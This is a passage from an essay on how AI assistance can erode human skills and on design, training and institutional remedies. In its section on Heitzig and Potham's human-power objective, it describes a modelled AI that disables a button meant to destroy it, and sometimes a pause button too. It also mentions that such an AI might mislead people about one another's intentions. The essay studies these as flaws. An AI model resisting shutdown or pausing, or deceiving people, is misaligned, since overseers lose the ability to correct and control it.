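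GPT Tutor was more accurate than GPT Base and also withheld answers. When the researchers repeatedly asked GPT Base for the answers, it was right only 51 per cent of the time. But Bastani and colleagues think students did worse because they copied its answers, not because wrong answers misled them. Faulty reasoning by GPT Base on a practice problem did not noticeably lower marks on the matching exam problem. Its arithmetic errors, which students should have been able to spot, lowered their practice marks about as much as its reasoning errors did. The chat records also support this explanation. Students with GPT Base most often just asked for the answer, while those with GPT Tutor sent more messages and learned to attempt the problems themselves.

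One of their own estimates makes this explanation less certain. On problems that GPT Base always answered correctly, students lost an estimated 0.035 marks on the exam, which is too small a loss to rule out chance. This case matters most today because current models rarely get school problems wrong.

Students also misjudged what they had learned. GPT Base users did not think they had learned less than other students, and GPT Tutor users believed they had done better on the exam when they had not. A school that relied on students' opinions would have missed the difference between their practice and exam marks. In *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026), Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, said they had tested a single tool with fairly simple instructions and that much more research was needed on long-term learning.

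### Making people think first

Designers of decision software were already trying to make people think before they took a computer's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing functions" in a meal-planning task. Depending on the design, people had to give their own answer first, wait for the AI's recommendation, or ask to see it. People using these designs followed bad recommendations less often than people who saw each recommendation at once with an explanation. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most.

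That experiment concerned single decisions, and a design that improves those may do little for learning. In Poulidis and colleagues' experiment, the app revealed a move only when chess players asked for one, yet they learned less than players without that option. Having to ask may make people question bad advice without ensuring that they learn.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested metacognitive feedback, which prompts people to notice how they are managing their own thinking. People who received it delegated less to an AI assistant. As with GPT Tutor, they scored about as well on a later test without AI as people who had never had the assistant, but no better.

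A few experiments have found gains from designing AI systems to keep users capable. *The Answer Machine* reviews an experiment by Li, Liu and Ye with 583 students in 12 analytics courses at Chinese universities. Students who practised with standard ChatGPT scored about 4 points lower on a paper exam than students who practised with a search engine. A third group used a chatbot with only about 200 words of instructions to break problems down and never give the final answer. This group scored about 9 points higher than the search engine group, and the benefit was still there weeks later.

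Students who already knew the subject well gained the most from the guided chatbot, so withholding answers may leave weaker students stuck. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) notes that researchers had not yet examined whether such tutors change their help when a student makes no progress. A good human teacher would eventually work through an example with a stuck student. GPT Tutor's instructions let it give more information to a student who kept struggling, but never the whole solution.

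Human supervision could catch some of these failures. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in UK classrooms, where human tutors approved the vast majority of draft messages from an AI tutor called LearnLM without changing them. This is good evidence about the quality of the messages, but the trial did not measure long-term learning.

### Whether people would use these designs

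Most people can open another chatbot, but the students in Turkey could not, because a teacher and a member of the research staff were watching. According to *The Answer Machine*, students in Li, Liu and Ye's experiment rated the guided chatbot more highly but used the ordinary one 12.9 per cent more. Impatience and competition both favour the easier product, as in the earlier example of the woman and her reports.

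In July 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that asks questions and gives hints. Students can switch it off at any time, so it will mainly attract those who already want to learn. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* cites a survey of science and engineering students in which 54 per cent used AI to support their own reasoning and 46 per cent used it as a shortcut to answers. Suppose each shortcut user loses 17 per cent of their exam marks and the others lose nothing. In a class of 100 with the same split, the average loss is 7.8 per cent. If 10 of the 46 shortcut users adopt the study mode and lose nothing, the average loss is still 6.1 per cent.

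A school can make such a mode compulsory, and an employer could do the same for trainees. It is less clear who would require it of a mid-career accountant, whose clients pay for correct accounts and have no reason to care whether she learns from the work. Hints also depend on a conversation. When an AI agent works alone for hours and returns a finished program, the user has no natural point at which to make a first attempt, so someone would have to decide in advance which parts of the job to leave to the user.

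### Empowerment as a training objective

GPT Tutor was an ordinary model with special instructions, but developers could instead change what they reward during training. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* argues that optimising AI for immediate helpfulness may undermine people's long-term capabilities, and treats this as a neglected kind of misalignment. One alternative is to reward an assistant for increasing its user's empowerment, a technical term for how many different outcomes the user can reliably bring about.

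Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined empowerment in 2005 as the channel capacity from a person's actions to later states of the world:

C = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the person's action and S′ is the later state. Their mutual information, I(A; S′), measures how much one could learn about the later state by knowing the action. The maximum is over every way of choosing among the available actions. A person with two buttons that reliably produce different results has 1 bit of empowerment. If both buttons do the same thing, she has none. If each button produces its intended result 90 per cent of the time and the other button's result otherwise, she has about 0.53 bits. If she can bring about any of k outcomes with certainty, her empowerment is log₂ k, so each additional bit doubles the number of outcomes.

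Unlike the machine in an assistance game, an assistant that maximises this quantity does not need to infer what its user wants. It can, for example, move an obstacle out of her way without predicting where she is going.

Channel capacity is hard to compute, so researchers have used approximations. In 2020 Yuqing Du and colleagues estimated a person's empowerment by simulating random actions and measuring how widely the final states varied. That works in simple environments, but the estimate includes control over many states the person would never try to reach. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Vivek Myers and colleagues introduced "effective empowerment", which measures how much a person's actual behaviour influences the future. They trained assistants on grid worlds with obstacles and on *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game. They also proved that enough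 long-term empowerment guarantees a minimum level of average reward when people's possible goals are spread evenly and every state is reachable.

#### An assistant that leaves decisions to the programmer

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code. When a programmer is writing a routine passage, her next keystrokes are easy to predict, so they carry little information about how the program will turn out. The paper's assistant writes such passages for her and stops where the program could go in several directions.

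To train the coding assistant, the researchers cut existing programs at random points and had a language model estimate the probability of the code that followed. The assistant learned to suggest the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold. When 18 programmers compared it with an untrained assistant that made suggestions of limited length, they preferred the trained one 78 per cent of the time. Its suggestions were about half as long, and it made about 208 per person, compared with 333 from the untrained assistant.

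This is encouraging evidence that people will sometimes choose an assistant that does less. However, the programmers chose it because it interrupted them less often with unwanted code, not because it made them practise. They worked alone before trying the two assistants but did not take a test without AI afterwards, so the study cannot show whether either assistant affected their skill.

The method may also give people less to do as AI improves. In the user study, the threshold corresponded to a probability of 1 in 16. If a model assigns each small piece of text a probability of 90 per cent, a continuation can run to 26 pieces before its total probability falls below the threshold. At 99 per cent, it can run to 275. A model that predicted its user better would therefore take over far more of her work, starting with the routine parts that beginners learn from.

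#### What the score leaves out

Suppose an assistant lets a woman reach any of 16 outcomes. When she starts using it, she can reach 8 of them without it, but after some years of relying on it, she can reach only 2 without it.

| | At the start | Some years later |
|---|---|---|
| With the assistant | 16 outcomes (4 bits) | 16 outcomes (4 bits) |
| Alone | 8 outcomes (3 bits) | 2 outcomes (1 bit) |

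A user may be able to do as much with an assistant as she could in an earlier year, but only a quarter as much alone. An objective that counts only what she can do with the assistant gives both years the same score. Effective empowerment has this weakness because Myers and colleagues measure a person's influence "while interacting with the robot". They compare their assistant to a good parent who enables a child to make decisions and flourish. But a parent expects the child to leave home eventually, and the formula doesn't account for a time when the person acts without the assistant.

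Training could even favour the loss of unaided ability. Suppose a more intrusive assistant would let the user reach 32 outcomes (5 bits) with its help and 2 (1 bit) alone, while a more restrained one would keep her at 16 (4 bits) with its help and 8 (3 bits) alone. If the objective counts only her aided bits, the intrusive assistant scores higher, 5 to 4. If it also counts her unaided bits, multiplied by a weight w, the intrusive assistant scores 5 + w and the restrained one 4 + 3w, so the restrained assistant scores higher whenever w is more than one half.

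Someone would have to choose that weight and find a way to measure the user's unaided ability. Designers could switch the assistant off from time to time or train it to predict how the user would manage without it. Predictions would inconvenience the user less, but developers would need to check them against real tests.

Counting outcomes also gives them all equal weight. Being able to arrange a screen in 16 ways counts as 4 bits, the same as being able to choose among 16 careers. Neither row of the table would show whether the woman still cared enough to use her options, and the loss of that motivation is Rousse's main concern.

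### A measure of human power

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham have tried to repair some of these defects. Their first version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), replaces channel capacity with a measure of how many possible goals a person can attain, given what she knows and how well she reasons. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a revised measure from a list of properties that they think it should have. With the value they recommend for one parameter, a person's power is

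I = log₂ Σ C²

where C is her chance of attaining a particular goal, reduced for delay, and the sum covers every goal she might have. Two goals that she can attain for certain and without delay give 1 bit. Four goals that she can each attain with a 50 per cent chance give log₂(4 × ¼), or 0 bits, because squaring the chances rewards reliability.

Since the sum includes goals she does not currently have, an assistant could not raise its score by teaching her to be content with less. This is an advantage over systems that maximise satisfaction, such as the assistant that reconciles Alice to fast food in Carroll and colleagues' example. Because the measure also accounts for human limits, an AI using it would avoid offering more options than a person could handle, and would sometimes ask her to confirm an order in case she had made a mistake.

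It matters whose power the AI protects. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) found simulated grid worlds in which an assistant that maximised its user's empowerment reduced a bystander's. In 106 such layouts, an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's in 52 per cent of cases and made no significant difference in the others. Across all the layouts, the user received less reward than with the first assistant. Heitzig and Potham give extra weight to people with little power. With their inequality parameter set at 3, if one person fell from 1 bit of power to 0, no increase in the power of seven others who start with 1 bit each could make up for it.

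This formula could protect a skill that other people need if the AI's model of the world included how one person's skill affects everyone else's options. The user would still bear the burden of practising.

#### Planning for the AI's own failure

Heitzig and Potham's basic objective still counts the help people receive from the AI. They expect such an AI to teach useful skills, but say the objective would need an addition to discourage dependence. They suggest having the AI plan as though it might stop working at any time, or even turn against human power, which would give it a reason to prepare people to manage without it.

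The strength of that reason depends on the assumed chance of failure. In the example above, the woman's unaided power falls by 2 bits. If the AI assumes a 1 per cent chance of failing, her expected loss is only 0.02 bits. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives extra weight to bad outcomes. In a simplified version for one person at one moment, with the relevant parameters set at 1, the loss is about 0.08 bits. A gain of 0.1 bits in her aided power could still outweigh that.

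Designers could tell the AI to assume that it will fail more often than it does. If it assumed its actual failure rate, its incentive to keep people capable would shrink as it became more reliable.

Dependence also affects whether the AI would let itself be paused. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the AI usually disables a button that would destroy it, because its permanent loss would leave people with less power. It usually leaves a pause button working, but disables that too if people are likely to press it often and would lose a lot of power while the AI was paused. In one example, a person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. The AI keeps the pause button only if she would press it on fewer than about 1 in 11 occasions. By their approximation, a gap of 20 bits instead of 10 would lower that limit to about 1 in 20.

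As a person's unaided ability declines, she needs this AI's help more. Enfeeblement could therefore make it harder to pause, because an AI designed to respect human control has less reason to do so once people depend on it. Russell's off-switch game has a similar weakness, but there the AI has less reason to defer because the person's judgement is poor.

Nobody has yet tested this objective on people, and Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find its flaws. They identify some flaws themselves, such as the possibility that the AI might mislead people about one another's intentions if false beliefs helped them cooperate. Still, the addition for system failure makes the objective account for what people can do without the AI, which most earlier work on empowerment left out.

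### Developers' rules about dependence

AI companies also publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude should not encourage reliance that is against a person's genuine interest, but it accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation changes if they have said they want to improve. OpenAI's Model Spec focuses more on emotional reliance and discourages behaviour that could isolate people or weaken their ties to others.

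Anthropic's rule follows considered preferences, and it is most useful to people who say what they want. The engineers in Anthropic's survey who worried about their debugging skills probably did not mention this worry each time they asked Claude to find a fault. Claude would then have to guess from their requests, which look the same whether or not an engineer hopes to stay in practice. The rule also does little to protect skills that mainly benefit others, since a person could decide after reflection that someone else should learn about the water supply.

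Some arguments support Anthropic's restraint. *Who's in Charge?* argues that people must discover their values for themselves and that developers should not train assistants to embody a predetermined set of good values. An assistant that gave everyone a lesson instead of the code they asked for would be imposing its developer's view of which skills matter. Asking a regular user once whether she wants to keep a skill would be less intrusive, and the assistant would not have to guess.

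Bastani and colleagues' trial shows that general instructions may not be enough. GPT Base's prompt described its goal as tutoring the student and helping her work through the problem. But the prompt also required it to follow her instructions carefully, so when she asked for the answer, it usually gave it. A rule against unhealthy reliance could fail in the same way whenever it conflicts with a rule to be helpful.

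### Testing whether assistants follow such rules

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests AI assistants for six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, not manipulating people's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and maintaining social boundaries. Language models write and check simulated requests, then score an assistant's replies, which makes it cheap to test many assistants.

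The assistants available in 2025 gave low to moderate support for human agency, with large differences across developers and behaviours. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, so a model can score well on average and still have a serious weakness. Models that were more capable or had more training to follow instructions did not consistently do better. Developers have since replaced most of these models, and the rankings may have changed. The finding about capability is more useful because it gives reason not to expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

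Encouraging learning is the behaviour closest to preventing enfeeblement, but the benchmark scores what an assistant writes, not its effect on the user. An assistant could score well by ending every finished solution with an offer to explain it, even if most users ignored the offer. Asking people whether they feel more capable would not be enough either, because GPT Tutor's users overestimated how well they had done on the exam. A stronger test would be to give several hundred people assistants with different benchmark scores and later compare what they could do without AI.

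A model that does well on a test of whether it keeps users capable might do so only in situations like those in the test. For instance, a model that learned to encourage students with homework might still write an entire program for a trainee engineer without mentioning learning. Developers could test for this by training a model on some subjects and testing it on others, including long agentic tasks. They would also need to check that the model had not become less helpful everywhere, since an experienced engineer with a deadline should still get her program.

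GPT Tutor relied on teachers' notes rather than on a trained disposition of this kind. For each of the 57 practice problems, teachers had written solutions, hints and warnings about common mistakes, which the chatbot received along with the problem. A school can write such notes for a syllabus that changes little from year to year. An engineering firm could write them for its training exercises, but not for faults nobody has seen before, which its engineers most need to learn to find.

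## Cultural and institutional remedies

A tutor that gives hints helps only the people who use it, and most adults can switch to an assistant that does the whole job. They will use the tutor only if they want the harder option or someone requires it. Russell hopes for a culture that would make people want it. Airlines, schools and now a computer science conference have relied on requirements.

### Russell's cultural movement

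At the end of *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes a cultural movement to turn people's ideals towards "autonomy, agency, and ability" and away from self-indulgence and dependency. He expects this to involve radical changes in how society works, but he doesn't say which laws, schools or organisations would bring them about.

Russell's comparison with Sparta deserves more attention than he gives it. A subject population called the helots farmed for Spartan citizens. Like the passengers on his cruise ship, the citizens lived on work done by others, yet they trained hard. Their ethos was only part of the reason. The state put boys through compulsory training from the age of seven, and a man who could not contribute his share of the communal meals lost full citizenship. Spartans also needed the training because the helots far outnumbered them and might revolt. Herodotus put the number of Spartan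 men at about 8,000 in 480 BC. Aristotle, writing in the following century, put it below 1,000, a decline partly due to poorer men losing their citizenship. Sparta shows that people who don't need to work can keep up a demanding discipline, but the Spartans did so under strict rules and a constant threat of revolt.

Russell's account of culture casts doubt on his own remedy, a movement that would praise ability after it had lost its use. He told 80,000 Hours that he thinks societies reward learning mostly because competence has been useful. If he is right, the movement would lack the support that kept earlier ideals alive. To succeed, it would have to make competence useful again, for instance through jobs or licences that require it, unless culture depends less on usefulness than he thinks.

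Russell also suggests that people might need superintelligent machines to help shape the solution and find the right balance for each individual. Finding that balance is a form of coaching, which some AI tutors already attempt. Shaping the solution is a larger task, because machines would help decide what people ought to admire, and people would then depend on AI to define the ideal of independence from it. That need not defeat the purpose, since children learn independence from parents who chose how to teach it. But under Russell's three principles, a machine aims to satisfy people's preferences, and the principles don't specify which new preferences it should encourage.

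*Positive Alignment* (2026) offers him a partial defence. Society, technology and personal development shape people's preferences all the time, so nobody can leave those preferences untouched. The paper also describes Confucian traditions of moral self-cultivation, which stress harmony and obligations to others. These traditions suggest that people could stay capable because their families, pupils and colleagues rely on them, which is a gentler model than Sparta's.

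### Four skills of caring

Rousse agrees that the response has to be cultural as well as technical, but would put the capacity to care before autonomy and ability. Each of the four skills that make up caring has implications for AI design.

| Skill | What a person does | What a designer should aim for |
|---|---|---|
| Receptivity | Lets something unplanned strike her as important | Leave room for chance and for things that do not fit her plans |
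| Linguistic articulation | Turns a vague sense that something is wrong into words she can share | Help her find her own words instead of drafting them for her |
| Commitment under uncertainty | Stakes herself on a project or a person without guarantees | Explain what is at stake without removing all the risk, and help her keep or revise earlier commitments |
| Conscientious coordination | Makes requests and promises, and repairs broken ones | Support these conversations instead of having AI conduct them for her |

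Rousse calls this a change "from catering to caring". The idea draws on the writer Brian Christian, who compares training AI to raising a child and expects the roles to reverse once AI is more capable than humans. An AI system that granted every wish would then resemble a carer who spoils a child.

The advice about articulation may be too strict. One of Rousse's examples is the phrase "sexual harassment", which helped women recognise mistreatment at work and organise against it. Most of these women saw their own experience in a phrase someone else had coined. A phrase suggested by an AI system could have the same effect, so AI drafting seems harmful mainly when users send the text without asking whether they mean it. Researchers could test this by asking people to explain and defend a letter a week after AI drafted it for them.

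Rousse concedes that caring is morally neutral, since members of a drug cartel care about their business too. Responsible caring also requires accountability, reciprocity and respect for other people's autonomy. Designers who followed Rousse's advice would face competition from easier products, and regulators could hardly help them, because they could not measure whether a dating app had left enough to chance.

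### Virtue ethics and religion

The philosopher Shannon Vallor, in *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), argues that people acquire virtues such as honesty, courage and self-control through practice, and that technology changes how much practice they get. She calls the possible loss of virtue from too little practice "moral deskilling". A robot that helps to look after an elderly man could let his exhausted daughter rest and make her a more patient carer. If it took over completely, she would lose opportunities to learn patience and empathy. Vallor's approach also fills the gap in Rousse's account shown by the cartel example, because virtue includes judging well what deserves care. Like Rousse's, her argument is philosophical and does not measure what AI users have lost.

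Aristotle's ethics can also support a case against regulation. In *Tool or Tyrant*, McCord argues that a good life consists of activities people must do themselves, so no tool can provide one. Even an automatic toilet flusher, McCord writes, removes "the tiniest act of virtue". McCord fears a "soft despotism" in which central powers keep people comfortable and passive, and thinks the traditions that protect excellence develop gradually and cannot be legislated. But McCord acknowledges that Aristotle wanted law to uphold a virtuous order. Few people would give up the hygiene of an automatic flusher for so small a virtue, so a society also has to choose which losses to resist.

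Religious leaders have given similar warnings. In January 2025 the Vatican published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI and human intelligence. It warns that heavy use of AI in education could erode students' ability to do things independently, and it criticises programs that give answers without prompting students to work them out. A year later, Pope Leo XIV warned in his message for the World Day of Social Communications that people who avoid the effort of thinking for themselves risk weakening their cognitive, emotional and communication skills. Neither document presents new evidence, but the Catholic Church runs many schools and could apply this advice in them.

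Religious practice is better evidence than these statements of whether a culture can preserve difficult learning. Many Muslims memorise the whole Qur'an, although recordings are available on any phone. Jews who follow the Daf Yomi programme study a page of the Talmud every day for about seven and a half years. Most of these people earn nothing from their study. They have a timetable, companions, public ceremonies and a belief that the study matters. This counts against Russell's view that respect for learning depends mostly on its usefulness. However, these communities preserve learning they hold sacred, and few people regard practical skills such as pump maintenance that way.

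### Rules that make people practise

Aviation uses both advice and binding rules to help keep pilots able to take over when automation fails. In a 2013 safety alert, the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low and to emphasise manual flying in training. Since 2019, US regulations have required airline pilots to practise certain manoeuvres by hand in a simulator, including recovery from a stall. Airlines pay for the simulator time and presumably pass some of the cost on to passengers.

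It is less clear which part of a pilot's flying skill needs protection. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator in 2014 and found that their basic control of the aircraft held up reasonably well. They had more trouble with the mental work of flying manually, such as keeping track of their position and recognising instrument failures. A rule that only counted minutes of hand-flying could therefore protect the part of the skill that fades less. The study did not compare pilots who had to practise with pilots who did not, so it does not measure the effect of such a rule.

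Examinations without AI give students a reason to learn what they could otherwise delegate, but they also demand effort, cause anxiety and require schools to pay for supervision. An exam alone may not be enough. In Bastani and colleagues' trial, students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse on an exam without AI, even though they knew it was coming. Their practice marks also counted, which rewarded copying. Because all the students took the exam, the trial cannot show how much they would have learned without it.

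Most professional exams come at the start of a career. A lawyer who passes the bar exam at 25 may never again have to show that she can build an argument unaided, whereas an airline pilot is retested in a simulator throughout her career. To keep their members from losing skills, other professions would need similar repeated tests.

#### Explaining a paper on video

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires every paper submitted for its 2027 meeting to include a video in which an author explains the paper. In *Explaining the New Policies*, STOC says it added the rule because people can use AI to solve important open problems without understanding them or knowing why anyone studies them. If such authors spoke at the conference, they might be unable to answer basic questions. Authors and reviewers may use AI as long as they disclose how.

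The rule protects the ability to understand a result, which is different from the ability to find it. Someone who let AI find a proof and then studied it for a month could make an excellent video. Understanding is a sensible priority for a research community, since people who understand a theorem can teach it, apply it and ask what comes next.

The video is an imperfect test, though. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a talk of 20 to 30 minutes by at least one author, who should be visible on screen. The other authors may not understand the paper at all. AI may help prepare the slides and organise the talk, so a presenter could recite an explanation she only half understands, and nobody can interrupt her with a question. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. If the authors submit no video, the conference treats the paper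 as withdrawn.

Authors do most of the work. Huiberts (2026), in *The STOC Video*, describes spending half a week on a polished video for STOC, which has asked for recorded talks since 2020. At that rate, making videos for all 1,665 papers on the conference's public list would take about 16 years of work. The actual figure should be much lower, because the conference does not ask for polish. If the 99 members of the programme committee divided the videos among themselves and watched each once, each member would spend roughly six to eight hours.

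Nobody knows yet whether the rule works. The organisers call their policies experiments, and STOC will announce its decisions on 1 February 2027. They had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years, so the new requirements did not prevent a large increase, though there might have been even more papers without them. To test whether the videos show how well speakers understand their work, the organisers could ask reviewers to rate each speaker's understanding and compare those ratings with how well the speakers answer questions in June.

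A related proposal would test understanding face to face. Lance Fortnow reports in *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) that a group of theory faculty want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. Live questions would expose memorised explanations. They would also take committees' and candidates' time, but only where a job depends on the answers. This proposal is also too recent for anyone to know its effect.

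Conferences have found it difficult to restrict AI use itself. FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, banned AI-generated text from papers in 2026. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ban with a duty to disclose for 2027. Because so many position papers seemed to break its AI policy, the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2026) decided that authors' declarations were not enough and began auditing how papers were produced. A ban on a tool works only if someone can detect its use, and it loses support as more people find the tool helpful. Testing what authors understand avoids both problems.

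### Is culture the only remedy?

Russell contrasts culture with technology, not with law, so he does not claim that only culture can prevent enfeeblement. He proposes an international campaign against cybercrime, based on an expanded treaty. He expects the campaign to create a broad cultural understanding that building uncontrollable AI is suicidal, so the law would help to create the culture. He also predicts rules against software that manipulates preferences or encourages addiction.

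Institutional remedies may still depend on culture in the end. An exam can make a student learn chemistry but can't make her curious about it. Rules in a democracy also last only while enough people support them. If voters came to see emergency drills for water engineers as pointless, a government could drop them to save money.

Culture may be the part of society that AI changes fastest. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people need time to develop cultural "antibodies" to new technology. They have spent decades learning about the dangers of spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media. AI may produce subtler versions of these dangers faster than people can learn to recognise them. Avoiding AI could also become harder, because someone who refuses to use it may lose touch with friends and public life. Unions and professional associations would lose members and fees as AI took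 over their members' work, just when they needed money to campaign for human skill.

Laws and professional standards can preserve a practice even when enthusiasm for it fades. Pilots, for example, have to attend simulator training even if they would rather skip it. Requirements can also change habits when persuasion has failed. In Britain, only about 40 per cent of drivers wore seat belts after years of publicity campaigns, but the figure rose above 90 per cent soon after the law made them compulsory in 1983. However, a seat belt takes seconds to fasten and a police officer can see whether a driver is wearing one, while keeping up a profession's skills takes years and is much harder to check.

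*Gradual Disempowerment* also argues against relying on the state, because citizens would have less control over their governments if those governments protected them from harmful cultural change by deciding what they may say and see. This is a serious objection to state control of media or AI companions, but a much weaker one to a rule that anaesthetists must practise without AI, which gives officials no say over anyone's opinions. Independent professional bodies could also set the tests, so that the government did not control every standard.

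Competition and lost competence are bigger threats to such rules. A country that requires practice may have higher costs than competitors that do not. The rules are also easiest to set up before they seem necessary, because examiners must be able to recognise good work, and a profession that waits until its experienced members have retired might have nobody left to design the test.

Remedies for enfeeblement are politically difficult. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, expects industries to favour strict standards for AI because one company's failure could damage them all. Aviation fits this pattern. After a crash near Buffalo in 2009 killed 50 people, Congress demanded better training for airline pilots. A gradual loss of skill may produce no comparable disaster. An accounting firm whose staff no longer understand the accounts could go on satisfying its clients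 for years, so neither the firm nor its regulator would feel much pressure to act.

### What to leave to design, rules and norms

Design is most useful for skills that mainly benefit the user and that she wants to keep. A language learner can choose an assistant that makes her attempt each sentence first, which requires no law. Designers can also follow much of Rousse's advice this way, for instance by building assistants that help a user clarify a decision without making it for her.

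Enforceable rules suit skills that other people depend on, that an examiner can test, and that employers or workers would otherwise let lapse. Flying an aircraft or running a water system by hand meets all three conditions. A town could require its water company to employ a few engineers who pass a yearly test with the AI switched off, and fund their practice through water bills. Residents would then share the cost of a skill that benefits them all, unlike in the earlier example, where the woman whose practice protected her town bore the whole cost herself.

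Norms have to cover what nobody can test or command, including curiosity, care for other people and the wish to understand public affairs. They also influence which skills a society considers important enough to protect by law. Political judgement is the clearest case. Self-government depends on it, but a government should not make voters pass a test, because it could use the test to exclude its opponents. Southern US states used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting until the federal government stopped them in the 1960s. Russell is right to emphasise culture for this part of the problem.
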